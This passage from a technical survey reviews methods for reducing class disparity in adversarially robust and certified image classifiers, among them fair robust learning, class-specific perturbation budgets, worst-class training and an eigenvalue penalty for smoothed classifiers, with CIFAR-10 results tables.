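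All six methods use interval bounds in some form, which may explain part of the overlap. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has an intrinsic difficulty, and that curriculum learning, which presents easy images before hard ones, might help certified training.

They counted images rather than classes, so the result doesn't directly measure class disparity. But if most of the hard images are in a few classes, those classes will do badly under every certified method. The trained networks are public, so anyone could sort the failures by class.

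### Weights and budgets for each class

The simplest remedy is to give errors on the hard class more weight. In the one-dimensional case with classes of unequal spread, training for budget 1 with double weight on the hard class moves the threshold back to −0.33, and both classes then have a robust error of 25.2%. The hard class's robust error falls by 10 points, but the average rises by 2.3 points because the classifier no longer minimises it.

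Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks in fair robust learning (FRL). FRL starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's errors on 300 held-out images. It counts errors on clean images separately from boundary errors, where the network classifies an image correctly until an attack changes it. If a class's rate of either kind of error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points, FRL increases that class's weight for that kind of error.

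A second version changes the class's training budget instead of its weight for boundary errors. With b for the class's boundary error, τ for the tolerance and s for a step size, it updates the budget by

$$\varepsilon_{\text{class}} \leftarrow \varepsilon_{\text{class}}\; e^{\,s\,(b-\tau)}$$

No budget may exceed 16/255, twice the budget used in testing. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates with the 5-point tolerance, all measured with PGD at 8/255. TRADES here uses its strong penalty on changes in the network's output.

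| Training | Average standard error | Worst-class standard error | Average attacked error | Worst-class attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES | 19.6% | 39.1% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| FRL, weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, budgets | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Changing the weights alone reduced worst-class standard error the most. Using both changes reduced worst-class error under attack the most, by 13.2 points. Average attacked error also fell by 3.7 points, probably because some classes trained with larger budgets. Part of the worst class's gain may therefore come from stronger training overall. Compared with TRADES, FRL with both changes had an average attacked error 3.4 points higher and a worst-class error 8.1 points lower.

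On SVHN, with both changes, the worst class's attacked error fell from 73.7% to 64.0% and its standard error fell from 19.8% to 12.8%. Both averages also improved, so there was no trade-off. These tests don't include AutoAttack, so the true robust errors may be higher.

Raising the weight on a class's boundary errors may barely improve its robustness, a limitation the single-threshold model doesn't capture. When Xu and colleagues raised this weight for deer to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes, the class's boundary error fell but its standard error rose, so its overall robustness hardly improved. Raising the perturbation budget for deer to as much as 2.5 times the original reduced boundary error without raising standard error.

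Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, analyse class-specific budgets in the two-curve model. They prove that a larger budget for the hard or rare class narrows the gap in both standard and robust error if the classes are far enough apart. In the one-dimensional case, budgets of 0.5 for the easy class and 1.5 for the hard class move the threshold to −0.26. Robust error at budget 1 is then 23.0% for the easy class and 26.4% for the hard class. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 3, but average robust error rises by 1.7 points.

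Most of that improvement comes from the easy class's smaller budget. If the easy class keeps a budget of 1, changing the hard class's budget can't bring the hard class's standard error below 18.1%, compared with 18.9% when both budgets are 1. The classes in this example are too close together for the proof's condition to hold at that setting.

Zhou and colleagues also let the easy class train on anti-adversarial images, which are altered to make them easier to classify. In their model, this moves the boundary further than changing the budgets alone. Their full method uses a small second network to choose whether to make each training image harder or easier to classify.

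### Worst-class training and smoothed classifiers

Worst-class training replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever class is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{c}\; L_c(\theta)$$

where L_c is the average loss under attack for class c. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) approaches this by repeatedly shifting weight towards the classes with the highest loss. *GF-Score* (2026) lists it among several remedies for adversarial training, along with CFA, which adapts the attack strength for each class. (*GF-Score* itself is an auditing method, which measures class disparity in a finished network without retraining it.)

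The more recent *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) trains on a teacher network's probabilities and tries to correct their bias between classes. It evaluates fairness partly by the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their average, so a method can't score well by making every class equally bad. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it reports results for the worst tenth of classes rather than the single worst class, because one class has too few test images.

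For smoothed classifiers, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, instead start from the confusion matrix, a table with one column for each true class. Each off-diagonal entry is the share of that class's images that the classifier assigns to a particular wrong class, and the diagonal is zero. Each column therefore sums to that class's error, and the largest column sum is the worst-class error.

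This maximum is awkward to optimise, so Jin and colleagues instead penalise the matrix's principal eigenvalue, which they compute as the largest singular value. The two can differ if the matrix isn't symmetric. With two classes, the largest singular value equals the worst-class error. With c > 2 classes, the worst-class error is at most √c times the largest singular value, and in simulations with random matrices the ratio was close to 1.

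The method recomputes the matrix in every epoch, using 100 noise samples. It then measures how strongly each entry affects the singular value and adds a matching penalty to the training images behind that entry. If cats classified as dogs affect the singular value most, those cat images get the largest penalty.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs with this penalty, and did the same with four remedies from adversarial training. The table gives certified accuracy at noise level σ = 0.25, first for all classes together and then for the worst class. FAAL is another fairness method designed for adversarial training.

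| Fine-tuning | l2 radius 0.12 | l2 radius 0.25 | l2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% / 42% | 60.0% / 32% | 42.8% / 20% |
| FRL | 67.6% / 42% | 59.4% / 34% | 42.4% / 20% |
| CFA | 68.2% / 44% | 60.6% / 32% | 43.2% / 22% |
| WAT | 67.0% / 46% | 59.2% / 34% | 42.0% / 24% |
| FAAL | 68.4% / 44% | 60.2% / 36% | 43.0% / 22% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 69.2% / 48% | 60.0% / 42% | 43.8% / 24% |

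WAT raised accuracy on the worst class by 2 to 4 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1. The eigenvalue penalty raised worst-class accuracy by 4 to 10 points without lowering the average. However, the test used only 50 images per class, so each image counts for 2 points and the largest gain is five images. The penalty also helped at the other noise levels, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the ranking of the methods is still uncertain.

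On Tiny ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy on the chosen class from 26% to 32% without a perturbation and from 12% to 18% at a radius of 0.05. Jin and colleagues chose the class that was worst before fine-tuning, and another class may have been worst afterwards.

Training on more noisy copies of each image may also help. Mohapatra and colleagues used ten copies of each CIFAR-10 image instead of one, at σ = 0.25. Standard accuracy rose from 55% to 68% on the worst class and from 90% to 92% on the best. But more copies are not always better. With 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class fell to 48%, and at σ = 0.5 it fell to 0%.

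### What has been tried with relaxations

The nearest experiment with a convex relaxation is from Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to prevent the most harmful mistakes, such as labelling a malicious program as harmless, and they modified COAP training to do so. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{clean}} + \alpha \sum_{j} \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\,y_i=j} \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k} C_{jk}\, e^{-\underline{z}_{ik}}\Big)$$

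Here N_j is the number of training images in class j, z̲_ik is COAP's lower bound on image i's margin over class k, and C_jk is the cost of mistaking class j for class k. A cost of zero removes that mistake from the robust part of the loss. Dividing by N_j gives rare and common classes equal total weight in that part, which should counter some of the imbalance effect that Hu and colleagues describe.

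On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans report much lower robust error on the mistakes they chose to target, with about the same overall standard accuracy as ordinary COAP training. The method could be used to reduce disparity between classes by setting high costs for every mistake on cats, for example. But Zhang and Evans aimed to reduce costly errors rather than equalise the classes, so their results don't show how much the worst class would gain or the others would lose.

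In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) pursue the same goal with smoothing, and describe the work of Zhang and Evans as the only comparable certified method before theirs. Their certificate ignores harmless mistakes, so it can cover a larger radius. Suppose that, at σ = 0.5, the correct label gets 60% of the votes, a harmless wrong label gets 35% and a dangerous one gets 5%. The ordinary certified radius is 0.16, but no change smaller than 0.47 can make the dangerous label win. The certified radius can therefore grow without any change to the network, because the guarantee covers fewer mistakes.

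FRL, class-specific budgets, worst-class training and the eigenvalue penalty appear not to have been tested with COAP, IBP or the hybrid losses. Class-specific budgets would be easy to add because these certified methods already compute a separate bound for each image. But a larger budget loosens the bound, so it could create more false errors in the class it is meant to help. Class weights leave the bound unchanged, so they may be safer to try first.
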